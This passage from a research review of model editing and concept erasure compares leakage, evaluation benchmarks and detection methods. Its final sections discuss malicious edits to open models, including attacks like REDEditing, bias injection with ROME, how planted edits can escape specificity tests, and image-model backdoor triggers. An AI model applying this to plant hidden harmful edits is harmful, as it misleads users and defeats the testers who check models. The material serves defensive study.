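Baser and colleagues probably raised the correlations by sampling pairs to cover a wide range of output changes in a trial with AlphaEdit. Most pairs in the full collection have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and they found that edits had little effect on the other fact when similarity was below about 0.7. A random sample would be mostly such pairs, whose order is largely noise, so the correlation would be lower even if CLaRE were just as good at picking out the few facts that an edit would change. An editor screening facts needs to know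 how many of the flagged facts would change and how many changes would be missed, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

The figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent within the paper. The main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the change in all scores. A layer-by-layer analysis, described as using the same pairs, gives 0.62 to 0.71 for the same layer. Even the lower figures are well above GradSim's, but the discrepancy makes the measure's accuracy on Llama 3, the newest of the three models, uncertain.

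Another problem with the distance between score lists is that adding the same amount to every score increases it without changing any of the probabilities. The correlations with the answer's probability are therefore the better evidence that facts were at risk, and they are somewhat lower than the correlations with the distance.

Baser and colleagues list six pairs with high similarity and supposedly little change, to show that CLaRE indicates a risk and not a certainty. One pair clearly fits that description. Editing the model's answer for the capital of Denmark barely affected its answer for the capital of Sweden, despite a similarity of 0.88. In the other five pairs, the logarithm of the right answer's probability changed by between 1.03 and 2.12. If these are natural logarithms, the probability rose or fell by a factor of between about three and eight. The top answer may have stayed the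 same, but these changes are not small, so they support the use of CLaRE as a warning.

CLaRE measures similarity between subjects more than between facts. In GPT-J, Audrey Hepburn's places of burial, birth and death each have a similarity above 0.7 with 1,218 to 1,233 other facts. The counts are nearly equal because all three vectors come from the last token of her name. When a prompt starts with the subject, the vector cannot depend on which fact follows, so CLaRE cannot distinguish a person's birthplace from their profession.

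The cut-off of 0.7 may not transfer between models either. The most connected fact in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship, has a cosine above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, while the most connected fact in Llama 3 has one that high with only 89. Either facts are much farther apart in Llama 3, or the same cosine means something different in the two models.

### When the edited facts overlap with each other

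Overlap can also make an edit less likely to work. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared batches of similar and dissimilar edits, inserting each batch into Llama 3 with MEMIT. The similar batches each had 100 statements of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", in French, in Chinese, or half in each. The dissimilar batch had 100 varied facts from zsRE, translated into the same two languages.

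| Batch | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Varied facts | 86% |
| Capitals, French | 71% |
| Capitals, Chinese | 64% |
| Capitals, both languages | 56% |

AlphaEdit showed a similar decline. MEMIT inserted 87% of a batch of 2,000 varied zsRE facts into the same model, so the number of edits does not explain the decline.

MEMIT's formula may explain why similar edits interfere with each other. Suppose an edit should change the output by 1 for the key (1, 0.1) and by −1 for the key (1, −0.1). The keys differ only in the second number, so the edit has to add 10 to the weight for that number. But MEMIT also limits how much an edit disturbs old memories. If it does this with a penalty of 0.02 times the square of the added weight, the best compromise adds only 5, and each output moves half as far as it should. With the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), each output moves 99% of the way under the same penalty.

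However, the capitals and the varied facts also differ in other ways. Gemini 3 generated the capitals, which share one sentence pattern, while the varied facts came from zsRE. Some cities may also be harder to insert than typical zsRE answers, and Yu and colleagues did not report how much the keys in each batch overlapped. The drop from about 68%, the average for the two single-language batches, to 56% for the mixed batch is easier to interpret because the source and sentence pattern stayed the same. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to meanings that French and Chinese share inside the model, but mixing languages could have caused it in other ways.

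They propose to remove the shared part from each edit, as follows.

1. They collect 2,000 statements that follow the same pattern as the edits but concern other facts, and record the model's internal vectors for them.
2. They find the four directions along which these vectors vary most. The columns of a matrix $U$ hold these directions, which stand for what the statements have in common.
3. For each edit, they subtract the vector for a statement of the current answer from the vector for a statement of the new one. The difference, $\Delta$, is the change they want.
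4. They remove the part of $\Delta$ that lies along the shared directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \Delta - UU^T\Delta$$

5. They train small added modules to move the model's internal vectors by $\Delta_{\text{orth}}$, with a gate that should open only at the subject's name.

The method leaves the original weights fixed, so it is not model editing in the sense used here, but a weight edit could in principle use the same projection. On the statements about capitals, the method succeeded 92% of the time, and its changes were a sixth as closely aligned with the shared directions as MEMIT's.

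The projection seems to account for little of that success. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits, Yu and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that pulls the vectors towards $\Delta_{\text{orth}}$. Success fell from 95.5% to 93.3%, and success on rewordings fell from 92.2% to 88.8%, but the score for unrelated questions stayed at 29%. Edits that overlapped less with the shared directions were therefore slightly more successful but leaked no less. After 2,000 zsRE edits, the method also scored lower than MEMIT on unrelated questions, at 30% against 32% in Llama 3 and 35% against 42% in Qwen2.5-7B.

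### Edits that move other topics

In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (July 2026) edited HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model that answers questions about medical scans, on questions about the brain and the lungs. They compared its internal vectors for four topics before and after the edits, which can show leakage between whole topics.

The edits were made with either LoRA or BalancEdit. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to the weight matrices. BalancEdit stores the edited weights of one layer separately and uses them only when a new input is close enough to a stored edit. The LoRA edits moved the average vectors for the abdomen and the heart as well as those for the two edited topics, the brain and the lungs. After the BalancEdit edits, almost all the movement was in the edited topics.

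Zhu and colleagues attribute the spread to crowding among the models' vectors, which they argue makes precise edits intrinsically difficult. In three medical models, the vectors for 4,000 image-text pairs all pointed in roughly the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.8.

A high average cosine can leave more room than this. If one shared component makes up 80% of every vector's squared length, the average cosine will be about 0.8 even if the remaining parts are all orthogonal to one another. ROME's matrix $C$ corrects for such a shared component, as with the rescaled keys in Llama 3. LoRA has no such correction, so the movement may reflect LoRA more than how the model stores organs.

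The link between movement and wrong answers is also incomplete. Zhu and colleagues measured how many previously correct answers survived a series of edits.

| Test in HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | LoRA | BalancEdit |
|---|---|---|
| A different question about the same image | 7% | 55% |
| The same question about an unrelated image | 59% | 34% |

LoRA did far worse on other questions about the same image, as the movement of all four topics would suggest. But it did better on unrelated images in all four medical models in the main comparison. If a general shift in the model's vectors fully explained these results, LoRA should have done worse on both tests.

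BalancEdit's mistakes show another way that overlap can be misleading. In the 34-billion-parameter version of the model, one edit corrected the diagnosis of a patient with consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Three months later the patient's lungs were clear. The unedited model had classified the later scan correctly, but the edited model reported consolidation again. The two scans presumably had similar vectors because they showed the same patient, but the right answer had changed.

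### Cause and correlation

Each of these experiments compares a model before and after an edit, so the edit certainly caused the changes. It is harder to establish whether overlap determined which outputs changed, because the experiments differ in what the researchers controlled.

Wang and colleagues compared targets that already differed in overlap, but those targets also differed in scope and in how thoroughly some methods removed them. Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Facts with similar vectors often involve the same kind of subject, and Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE against only one other method, GradSim. Comparing CLaRE with a measure of sentence similarity from an ordinary text encoder would show whether looking inside the edited model improves the predictions.

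Zhu and colleagues changed the editing method but kept the same model. Their result is good evidence that the method affects how far changes spread, but it does not test the effect of overlap, which was the same for both methods at the start. Yu and colleagues came closest to a causal test by removing one part of their training objective. This increased the overlap with the shared directions, but it also removed the whole target that the vectors were supposed to reach, so even the loss of two percentage points may have another cause.

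For rank-one edits such as ROME's, the formula for $p$ gives the effect of overlap on the edited matrix's output. It is still unclear how often that effect persists through the later layers and changes an answer. Researchers could test this by calculating $p$ for randomly chosen pairs of facts, predicting the change in the matrix's output, and checking the prediction against the model's answers. CLaRE's results suggest that the prediction would often be right for the most similar pairs.

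Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, did vary the relation between a concept and everything else, but they did not change the language model. They trained a separate network to remove attributes such as gender from the model's vectors. In a simulation, they gradually increased the statistical dependence between the attribute and the information they wanted to keep. A small dependence made the removal only slightly worse.

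A similar experiment is possible for model editing. Hu and colleagues found that people whose names end the same way can have almost identical keys in an early layer. Researchers could train small models on the same set of invented biographies, giving some pairs of people names that end in the same token and other pairs names that do not. They would then edit one person in each pair at that layer. The facts, wording and editing method would be the same, so if the other person's answers changed mainly when the names shared an ending, overlap would be the cause.

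## Do the usual tests of an edit reveal leakage?

Many tests of an edit leave out concepts that overlap with its target. If the edit mainly damages those concepts, the tests will miss most of the damage. According to Saha and colleagues, much later work on concept erasure reused an early protocol that scores ten object classes and general image quality. UCE's good results on fish, churches, golf balls and parachutes came from this kind of test.

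### Erasing "cat"

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that tests concepts closer to the target. A language model generated concepts likely to be entangled with each target, and people discarded those that image models could not draw reliably. The researchers then erased each target from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five methods. For each concept, they generated ten images from each of more than ten prompts and used CLIP to check whether each image showed the right thing.

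These are the shares of images that CLIP recognized before and after "cat" was erased. Receler adds small trained layers after the cross-attention layers, and MACE trains a small addition for each erased concept and merges it into the weights.

| Concept | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (target) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Kitten | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
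| Tiger | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Lynx | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Panther | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Hot air balloon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| House | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five methods look perfect when tested only on balloons and houses, but they differ on wild cats. Receler removed cats and kittens most thoroughly but also removed most of the tigers, lynxes and panthers. AdvUnlearn kept nearly all the tigers but also 87% of the kittens, so its edit was incomplete.

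Cats are an extreme case for Receler. Averaged over ten erased objects, Receler reduced recognition of similar objects from 85% to 65%, about the same as ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn. UCE did best, at 83%. The drops were larger for artists' styles, with recognition of similar artists falling from 69% to 61% with UCE and to 23% with Receler.

An average can hide a badly damaged neighbour even when the test includes it. After UCE erased "goat", CLIP still recognized 96% of bighorn sheep, but recognition of ordinary sheep fell from 99% to 37%. A test limited to look-alikes would also miss damage to concepts that are associated with the erased one but don't look like it. After Receler erased "lock", recognition of keys fell from 98% to 30%.

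The classifier, CLIP, can also be wrong. It recognized a seal in only 53% of the unedited model's pictures of seals, and in 67% to 74% after ESD, MACE or UCE was used to erase the concept. Either those erasures failed completely or CLIP is unreliable on seals, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Why averages over ordinary captions miss the damage

Papers on erasure often report how well the edited model's images match a large set of everyday captions. Suppose 50 captions out of 10,000 mention a wild cat, and an edit spoils all 50 images, lowering their match score from 0.31 to 0.20. The overall average would fall only from 0.3100 to about 0.3094. That drop is too small to notice, even though the model could no longer draw wild cats.

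FID is no better at revealing leakage, because it compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and doesn't check any image against its caption. In one of Amara and colleagues' examples, a model from which MACE had erased "cat" was given a prompt describing a tiger on a rocky outcrop and produced a picture with no animal in it. That picture could still pass as a good landscape under FID.

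As with TRUST, the captions may come from the collection used to preserve the model. For example, AdvUnlearn uses COCO prompts as its default preservation set.

Recognition scores also miss some damage, because a distorted tiger may still be recognizable. Amara and colleagues scored visible flaws using a model trained on human ratings, with higher scores for cleaner images. Erasing "cat" with the three methods they tested lowered the score for related concepts from 88 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images showing concepts that the edit should have preserved. One image in each pair came from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. Participants tended to prefer the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions.

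### A tree of concepts

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (August 2025) organizes its test as a tree. The top level has 11 broad categories, such as vehicles and furniture. The next level has 79 objects from COCO, and each object branches into versions with a size, a colour, a material or some combination, such as "a small red wooden car". Each object has 64 prompts, for a total of 5,056.

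For any target, the *erase set* is the target and everything below it in the tree, and the *preserve set* is everything else. These sets define the scope of the edit in advance. For example, erasing "car" should remove red cars and leave buses unchanged.

On the erase sets, recognition fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%, depending on the method. The erasures worked well near the target and less well on more distant variants. When the target was a whole category, they barely worked. After "vehicle" was erased, between 92% and 95% of the images for cars, buses and their variants still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before. In the detailed results, seven of the eleven categories stayed above 80% on this measure for every method, although the paper's introduction counts six. Kitchen items were among the easiest to remove, but at least 59% of the images still showed one.

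On the preserve sets, recognition fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. It fell most for concepts close to the target.

These averages are surprisingly low. Most concepts in a preserve set have little to do with the target (the set for cars includes forks and handbags), so the averages imply heavy damage to unrelated objects. EraseBench found no such damage in its two controls, and Wang and colleagues found that nearly every method preserved controls much better than neighbours. The results may differ because prompts with several attributes are easier to disturb, or because the averages cover a narrower set of concepts than the definition implies. The effect is in the same direction as in the other studies, but its size may depend on the prompts.

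Saha and colleagues also tested prompts that combine the target with another object, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The second object sometimes took on the first one's attribute. With "couch" erased, for example, the model drew blue potted plants. This kind of transfer occurred in 35% of images from the unedited model. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with UCE to 61%, depending on the method.

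Maps of the model's attention suggest how this happens. After an edit erased "bench", the attention for the word "wooden" moved to a bird elsewhere in the picture, and the model drew a wooden bird. The prompt still contained the erased word, so this is weaker evidence of shared storage than the loss of lynxes after erasing "cat". The colour or material may simply have moved to the only object left.

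Attention also differed between successful and failed erasures. In an unedited model, attention to an object's name is usually concentrated when the object appears and scattered when it does not. After erasure, Saha and colleagues found the reverse, with attention most scattered when the target still appeared. This relationship held across six methods, but it doesn't show whether scattered attention causes an erasure to fail.

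### Neighbouring facts in language models

CounterFact, a dataset from Meng and colleagues for testing edits to language models, includes prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. For example, after an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model should still give "French" a higher probability than "English" as Montesquieu's mother tongue.

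This catches one kind of leakage, where the new answer spreads to others who shared the old one, but it misses a shift to any third answer. If an edit cut the probability of "French" for Montesquieu from 60% to 3% and raised "German" to 80%, the model would still pass as long as "English" stayed below 3%. These prompts also don't cover other facts about Darrieux.

In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement in front of each of these prompts in a test called CounterFact+. They also ran the test on GPT-J and got these scores for single edits.

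| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

MEMIT was the most specific method on the first test, and fine-tuning was the most specific on the second. Compared with the unedited model, MEMIT lost 1 point on the first test and 23 on the second, ROME lost 4 and 30, and fine-tuning lost 4 and 9. However, fine-tuning's edits carried over less well to rewordings.

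### Other facts about the same subject

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests both what should follow from an edit and what should not. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, uses facts from Wikidata and has about 19 to 27 questions per edit, divided into six kinds. In the paper's running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

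| Kind of question | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Prince is now one of them |
| Fact about the new answer | What do Prince's siblings do? | Carminowe's profession counts |
| Fact that leads to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one of them |
| Another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Carminowe is now one of them |
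| Other answers that remain true | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The first four kinds reveal incomplete edits, and the last two reveal leakage. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so an edit that did not change the subject's other facts would score 100% on the last row. In GPT-2 XL, MEND averaged 34%, ROME 38% and MEMIT 39%.

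On CounterFact's neighbours, ROME had lowered the same model's score by about 3 points. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because RippleEdits requires the model to produce the right answer, while CounterFact only compares two candidates. The keys may also contribute. ROME and MEMIT edit at the last token of the subject's name, where the key is similar whether the question is about Prince's sibling or his mother. An edit that changes one answer therefore changes the other almost as much. CounterFact's neighbours have different names, so this effect doesn't apply to them.

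Incomplete edits were common too. Averaged over all six kinds of question, the three editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, beating ROME by an average of 29 points in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In a sample of ROME's failures on that model, only about a fifth of the responses gave the old answer. The rest gave another wrong answer or none, and a test that checks only for the old fact would miss them.

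These results are from 2023, but newer models have the same problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that edited models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families scored 41% to 65% on other facts about the subject, using 100 edits to popular subjects. It reports 100% for other answers that remain true, but the original benchmark has only about one such question for every two edits, so models have few chances to fail that part of the test.

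### What recent re-evaluations found

The way researchers score answers can also make an edit look better than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct preceding words of an answer, with the kind of test Ren and colleagues used, in which the model writes the whole answer itself. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%. In the second, more realistic test, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the questions that Llama-2-7B had got wrong.

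They separated the causes on Llama 3 with 3,000 questions. For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowered success only from 98.5% to 96.7% with plain prompts, and from 93% to 85% when the prompt included an instruction. Many tests also cut the model's output at the length of the correct answer, which had a larger effect. Letting the model finish lowered ROME's success from 95% to 48% with plain prompts and from 78% to 56% with the instruction, because the model often went on to repeat itself or add false statements.

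This inflation affects scores for whether edits work more than scores for whether they leak. After single edits, specificity stayed high for most methods even under the realistic conditions. For ROME on Llama 3, it was 92%, compared with 98% under the old scoring. For one kind of fine-tuning, however, it fell from 92% to 61%. But Yang and colleagues drew their specificity questions at random from another dataset. For instance, they paired an edit about Grete Stern's husband with a question about when a clock tower in London was built. These questions are controls, so a high score on them does not rule out damage to neighbours.

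Even controls reveal damage when it is very severe. After 1,000 successive edits, average specificity was 21%, but that average includes GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the weights and scored 100%. Without GRACE, the average for each of the three models was about 5% or lower.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* examines the specificity score. The researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, varying λ, the weight on preserving old memories. They compared CounterFact's score with the share of prompts for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same.

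| λ | Right answer for neighbours | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (typical) | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% |

At the typical setting, the usual score fell by less than 2 points while nearly a quarter of the top tokens changed. On zsRE, the usual score rose from 38.5% to 43.4% although only 44% of the top tokens stayed the same. That score uses teacher forcing, which can reward fluency. A model given "Massachusetts" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The unedited model could give the expected answer to only about a third of the zsRE questions, yet on the rest it predicted 38% of the answer tokens correctly.

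The usual scores also ranked ten editing methods inconsistently across the two datasets. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for one score and −0.09 for another, compared with 0.97 for the new measure, agreement on the top token. But the new measure can exaggerate leakage. If an edited model begins with "Weaving" where it used to begin with "The actor", the top token has changed even though the fact is the same.

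### Which changes are errors?

Some related answers should change along with the target, as in the earlier example of the Louvre and the language spoken outside it. These changes would count as leakage under a score based on agreement with the unedited model if the sample included those questions.

For RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations to determine which other facts an edit should change. Even these rules are debatable. In one passage, they say that adding a sibling for Prince should not change who his mother is, but in another they give a rule by which the sibling's mother becomes the subject's mother too. Both are defensible, because the new sibling could be a half-brother. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should change.

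People may also choose the wrong neighbours to test. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that side effects follow correlations inside the model, which can differ from what people consider related. *RippleBench* (2025), a framework for measuring side effects of unlearning and editing, finds topics around the target by retrieval from Wikipedia. This avoids a simple division between what to forget and what to keep, but retrieval can pick up words that merely occur together.

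A partial solution is to sort test prompts before the edit into those whose answers should change, those whose answers should stay the same, and those where either would be acceptable. Someone erasing "cat" would have to say in advance whether also losing "lynx" is an error. Only results from the first two groups should count as successes or failures. For the third, it is enough to report how much changed.

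### A test set with four kinds of prompt

A useful test set would include four kinds of prompt, each scored separately. The examples below are for erasing "couch" from an image model and for changing Darrieux's mother tongue to English.

| Group | Image model | Language model | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | An armchair | Montesquieu's mother tongue, Darrieux's birthplace | Leakage through overlap |
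| Controls | A traffic light | The capital of Japan | General damage |
| Compositions | A large red couch, a blue couch beside a plant | The edited statement followed by a question about Montesquieu | Incomplete edits and leakage when the target is in the prompt |
| Indirect prompts | A long padded seat for three people | The mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…* | Incomplete edits |

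Tests for leakage should include neighbouring concepts chosen in several ways, such as by appearance, association, shared names and similarity inside the model. Some of these neighbours should be absent from the editor's preservation set. Testers should also score each concept on the unedited model, and report the worst result among the neighbours as prominently as the average.

Researchers should run all four groups of tests on the same edited model, because improving one score can worsen another. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the preservation set for "cat", the model's pictures of those animals improved, but as the list grew, the erased cats gradually reappeared.

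## What does failed isolation mean for malicious edits?

Anyone can download an open model, edit it and publish the result. An attacker who does this wants harmful output on the chosen topic and normal output everywhere else. Failed isolation can hinder the attacker, because damage to ordinary outputs may expose the edit, but it can also help, because a single edit may spread harm to questions it did not target.

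### Visible damage in image models

Guo and colleagues tested both possibilities by comparing EvilEdit, which they say ignores the links between concepts, with their own attack, REDEditing, which accounts for them. Each attack made Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw zebras when asked for cats. After EvilEdit, pictures of a man feeding a "cat" had areas that made no visual sense, while REDEditing's looked more natural.

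The table shows how often each attack worked and how it affected images generated from ordinary captions. Lower is better for FID, which measures image error, and higher is better for caption match.

| Model | Attack success | FID on ordinary captions | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 19.5 | 30.9 |
| EvilEdit | 82.0% | 45.5 | 21.8 |
| REDEditing | 91.3% | 25.3 | 27.0 |

EvilEdit more than doubled the error, while REDEditing raised it by about 30%. The paper's text gives a difference of less than 1.3% between REDEditing and the clean model, but its table contradicts this. Three older fine-tuning attacks scored between 30.1 and 46.5, so REDEditing still did the least damage of the five.

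These figures come from one harmless pair, cats and zebras. Both are four-legged mammals, and an edit between similar concepts should leak less, as with close replacements in concept erasure. Harmful content is likely to be less closely related to the innocent word that an attacker ties it to, so the damage could be greater. The damage also varied between models. REDEditing's FID on SDXL was 92.1, although Guo and colleagues give no FID for the unedited SDXL to compare it with.

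A rise in FID from 19.5 to 25.3 would be hard to notice in any single picture. Someone who has only the edited model has no original score to compare with, and ordinary image models produce flawed pictures too. As with concept erasure, FID could also miss severe damage to a few neighbours of the edited word.

### Does injected bias spread in language models?

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inserting one stereotyped sentence makes a language model more biased in general. The test questions asked for something the context does not reveal, such as a secretary's gender when the text says only that a woman and a man were late, so the right answer was that nobody can tell. After ROME or fine-tuning inserted a sentence about gender into Llama 3 (8B), bias scores rose for gender and for most other categories, including race and religion.

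The effect varied widely from sentence to sentence. Across five sentences about gender, the standard deviation of the race score was 12 points with ROME and 22 with fine-tuning. The published deviations imply that each category had only about 25 questions, so one changed answer would move a score by 4 points.

It is unclear from the scores what spread, because the scoring counted any definite answer as biased, including one that went against the stereotype. An edit that made the model less likely to answer "unknown" would raise every bias score, even if the model had learned no new stereotype about race or religion. Such a change in how the model answers uncertain questions would still be leakage and could still harm users.

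Two studies of moral judgements reached different results. In *CounterMoral* (March 2026), Ripa and Davies edited GPT-2 XL to change its moral judgements, for example to associate cheating on an exam with creativity instead of dishonesty. After edits with ROME, the model almost always gave the new judgement on the original prompt, but only 27% of the time when the action was reworded. On neighbouring actions, the average change in probability was 0.0004.

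That small number is weak evidence of isolation. If an edit cut the probability of "irresponsibility" from 0.1% to 0.01%, the model would become ten times less likely to use the word, but the score would record a change of only 0.0009. Ripa and Davies first tried the usual specificity score, which was identical for every method. They describe their test of side effects as limited.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects in open models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. A single edit changed how accurately the models answered moral questions across several datasets. Part of this could be a change in which answer the models tend to give, as with the bias scores. If an edit made a model call everything immoral, its accuracy would move towards 50% on datasets with equal numbers of moral and immoral actions.

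Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also cause broad misbehaviour, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which even harmless training data weakened a model's safety training. These results are not direct evidence about concept isolation, because fine-tuning trains the model further instead of editing a chosen fact or concept.

An edit that spreads to other concepts helps an attacker who wants a generally biased model, but not one who wants to plant a single false claim unnoticed.

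### Why a clean score does not clear a model

Chen and colleagues found that using ROME to insert a biased sentence into Llama 3 changed its score on each of four general tests by less than half a point, and concluded that such edits are hard to notice. But before the edit, the model scored 99.6% on one of the tests, a set of school mathematics problems. This is implausibly high for Llama 3 and suggests that the scoring was too lenient to reveal damage.

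*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern, but its results for biased edits match Chen and colleagues' to the last decimal place, so they are not an independent replication. Its results for false facts are new, and they show that the measured damage depends on which questions are asked. General scores mostly changed by about a point after five edits with ROME. In a separate test of answers that should have stayed the same, only 41% to 50% did after editing with ROME, and 37% to 44% after editing with MEMIT, depending on the model.

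A perfect specificity score shows only that the tested outputs did not change, so a model with one could still contain a malicious edit. The harm is in the edit's target, which specificity tests deliberately exclude by using unrelated prompts. Suppose an attacker changes the answers about one subject out of 100,000, and a tester asks about 1,000 subjects chosen at random. The chance that the test includes the edited subject is 1%. If the edit also leaks into 99 other subjects, the chance that it includes at least one affected subject rises to about 63%.

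Leakage makes a malicious edit easier to find, as long as the tester can recognize a changed answer. Methods that improve isolation for honest editors could therefore also make malicious edits harder to detect.

Testers are more likely to find a malicious edit if they concentrate on subjects an attacker would be likely to choose, such as vaccines or election candidates, and on neighbouring subjects. It also helps to ask about the consequences of a fact. After ROME had inserted false facts into Llama 3 with complete success, Mao and colleagues found that the model answered only 21% of multi-step questions in line with those facts. A contradiction between a model's direct answer and its answers about consequences is therefore a reason to investigate, although unedited models also contradict themselves.

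Fixed questions can also miss changes nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares open-ended text from two models and generates hypotheses about how they differ. One hypothesis from its knowledge-editing study was that one model kept bringing up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the topic.

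### Detecting an edited fact

A defender who suspects that a particular fact has been edited can examine how the model produces it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a simple classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones using the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, its next-token probabilities, or both. The paper edits GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods and prompts them with rewordings of the original prompts, since a defender would not know which prompt the attacker used.

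ROME's edits were the easiest to detect. The edited model was unusually confident in the new answers, and a cut-off on one combination of the vector's numbers separated most edited facts from unedited ones. MEMIT's edits were somewhat harder to separate, and the same analysis could not separate edits from MEND and MALMEN, two methods that train a second network to produce the edits. The combined classifier was still a strong baseline overall. It also worked across different versions of the same underlying model, so a defender could train it on practice edits.

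This approach requires the defender to have a list of facts to check, and the classifier may fail on an unfamiliar editing method. Mao and colleagues found that detectors worked well on the methods they were trained on but generalized poorly to others.

Detecting an edit also doesn't reveal the intent behind it, so someone still has to find out what the edit changed. A company that corrects an outdated fact with ROME may leave the same traces as an attacker who inserts a false one. Chen and colleagues likewise found no noticeable difference in general test scores between edits that corrected errors and edits that introduced misinformation or bias.

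### Reading an edit from the weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to recover the inserted answer without knowing which fact had been edited. They made 600 training edits and trained one layer of the model to output the inserted answer when the corresponding edited matrix was in place. The text input was always the same meaningless sequence, so only the matrix carried information about the answer. They then tested the method on new edits, including edits to kinds of fact that were absent from the training set.

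They also found a way to reverse edits. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. ROME adds a rank-one change, which is often strong enough to show up among the strongest parts. Removing those parts can therefore remove the edit while leaving most of the matrix in place. The last two columns below show the results of removing the 15 strongest parts.

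| Model edited with ROME | Inserted answer identified | Identified for new kinds of fact | Original output restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 100% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 94% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96% | 91% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91% | 87% | 63% | 25% |

Reversal needs no training and no copy of the original weights. Like the shared mask that reversed most ROME and MEMIT edits, it shows that much of the old knowledge can still be recovered after an edit. Reversal worked less well in the two newer models, where the edit was less concentrated in the strongest part. The similarity between that part and ROME's change was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL but only 0.20 in Llama 3.

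Identifying the inserted answer is less practical than the high scores suggest. Youssef and colleagues trained their system on edits they made to the original model, and a defender who has that model can subtract its weights from the suspicious ones. After a ROME edit, the difference would be a rank-one change in one matrix and zero everywhere else. The trained system would still help interpret that change, since subtraction does not give the inserted answer in words.

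The same technique can help detect an edit when no original is available. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 passages of ordinary text while removing between 0 and 15 of the matrix's strongest parts. With GPT-J, the edited matrices averaged 2.46 different continuations per passage, against 1.37 for the unedited one. With Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.84 against 1.36, so a reliable cut-off would be harder to set.

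Most of these results concern a single edit, but a real model might contain many legitimate edits and a few malicious ones. Failed isolation can then make it hard for a defender to remove a malicious edit without losing legitimate ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) made 1,000 edits and tried to reverse only some of them. In GPT-2 XL, the reversal restored the original output for 92% of the selected edits but left the output unchanged for only 36% of the others. In Llama 3, the figures were 81% and 63%.

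### Backdoor detection in image models

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase triggers harmful output. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) divides defences for image models into those that act during training, those that examine the model and those that screen each prompt. Defences that act during training can't stop an attacker who edits the finished weights. The other two must handle an enormous number of possible triggers and interactions between the words of a prompt.

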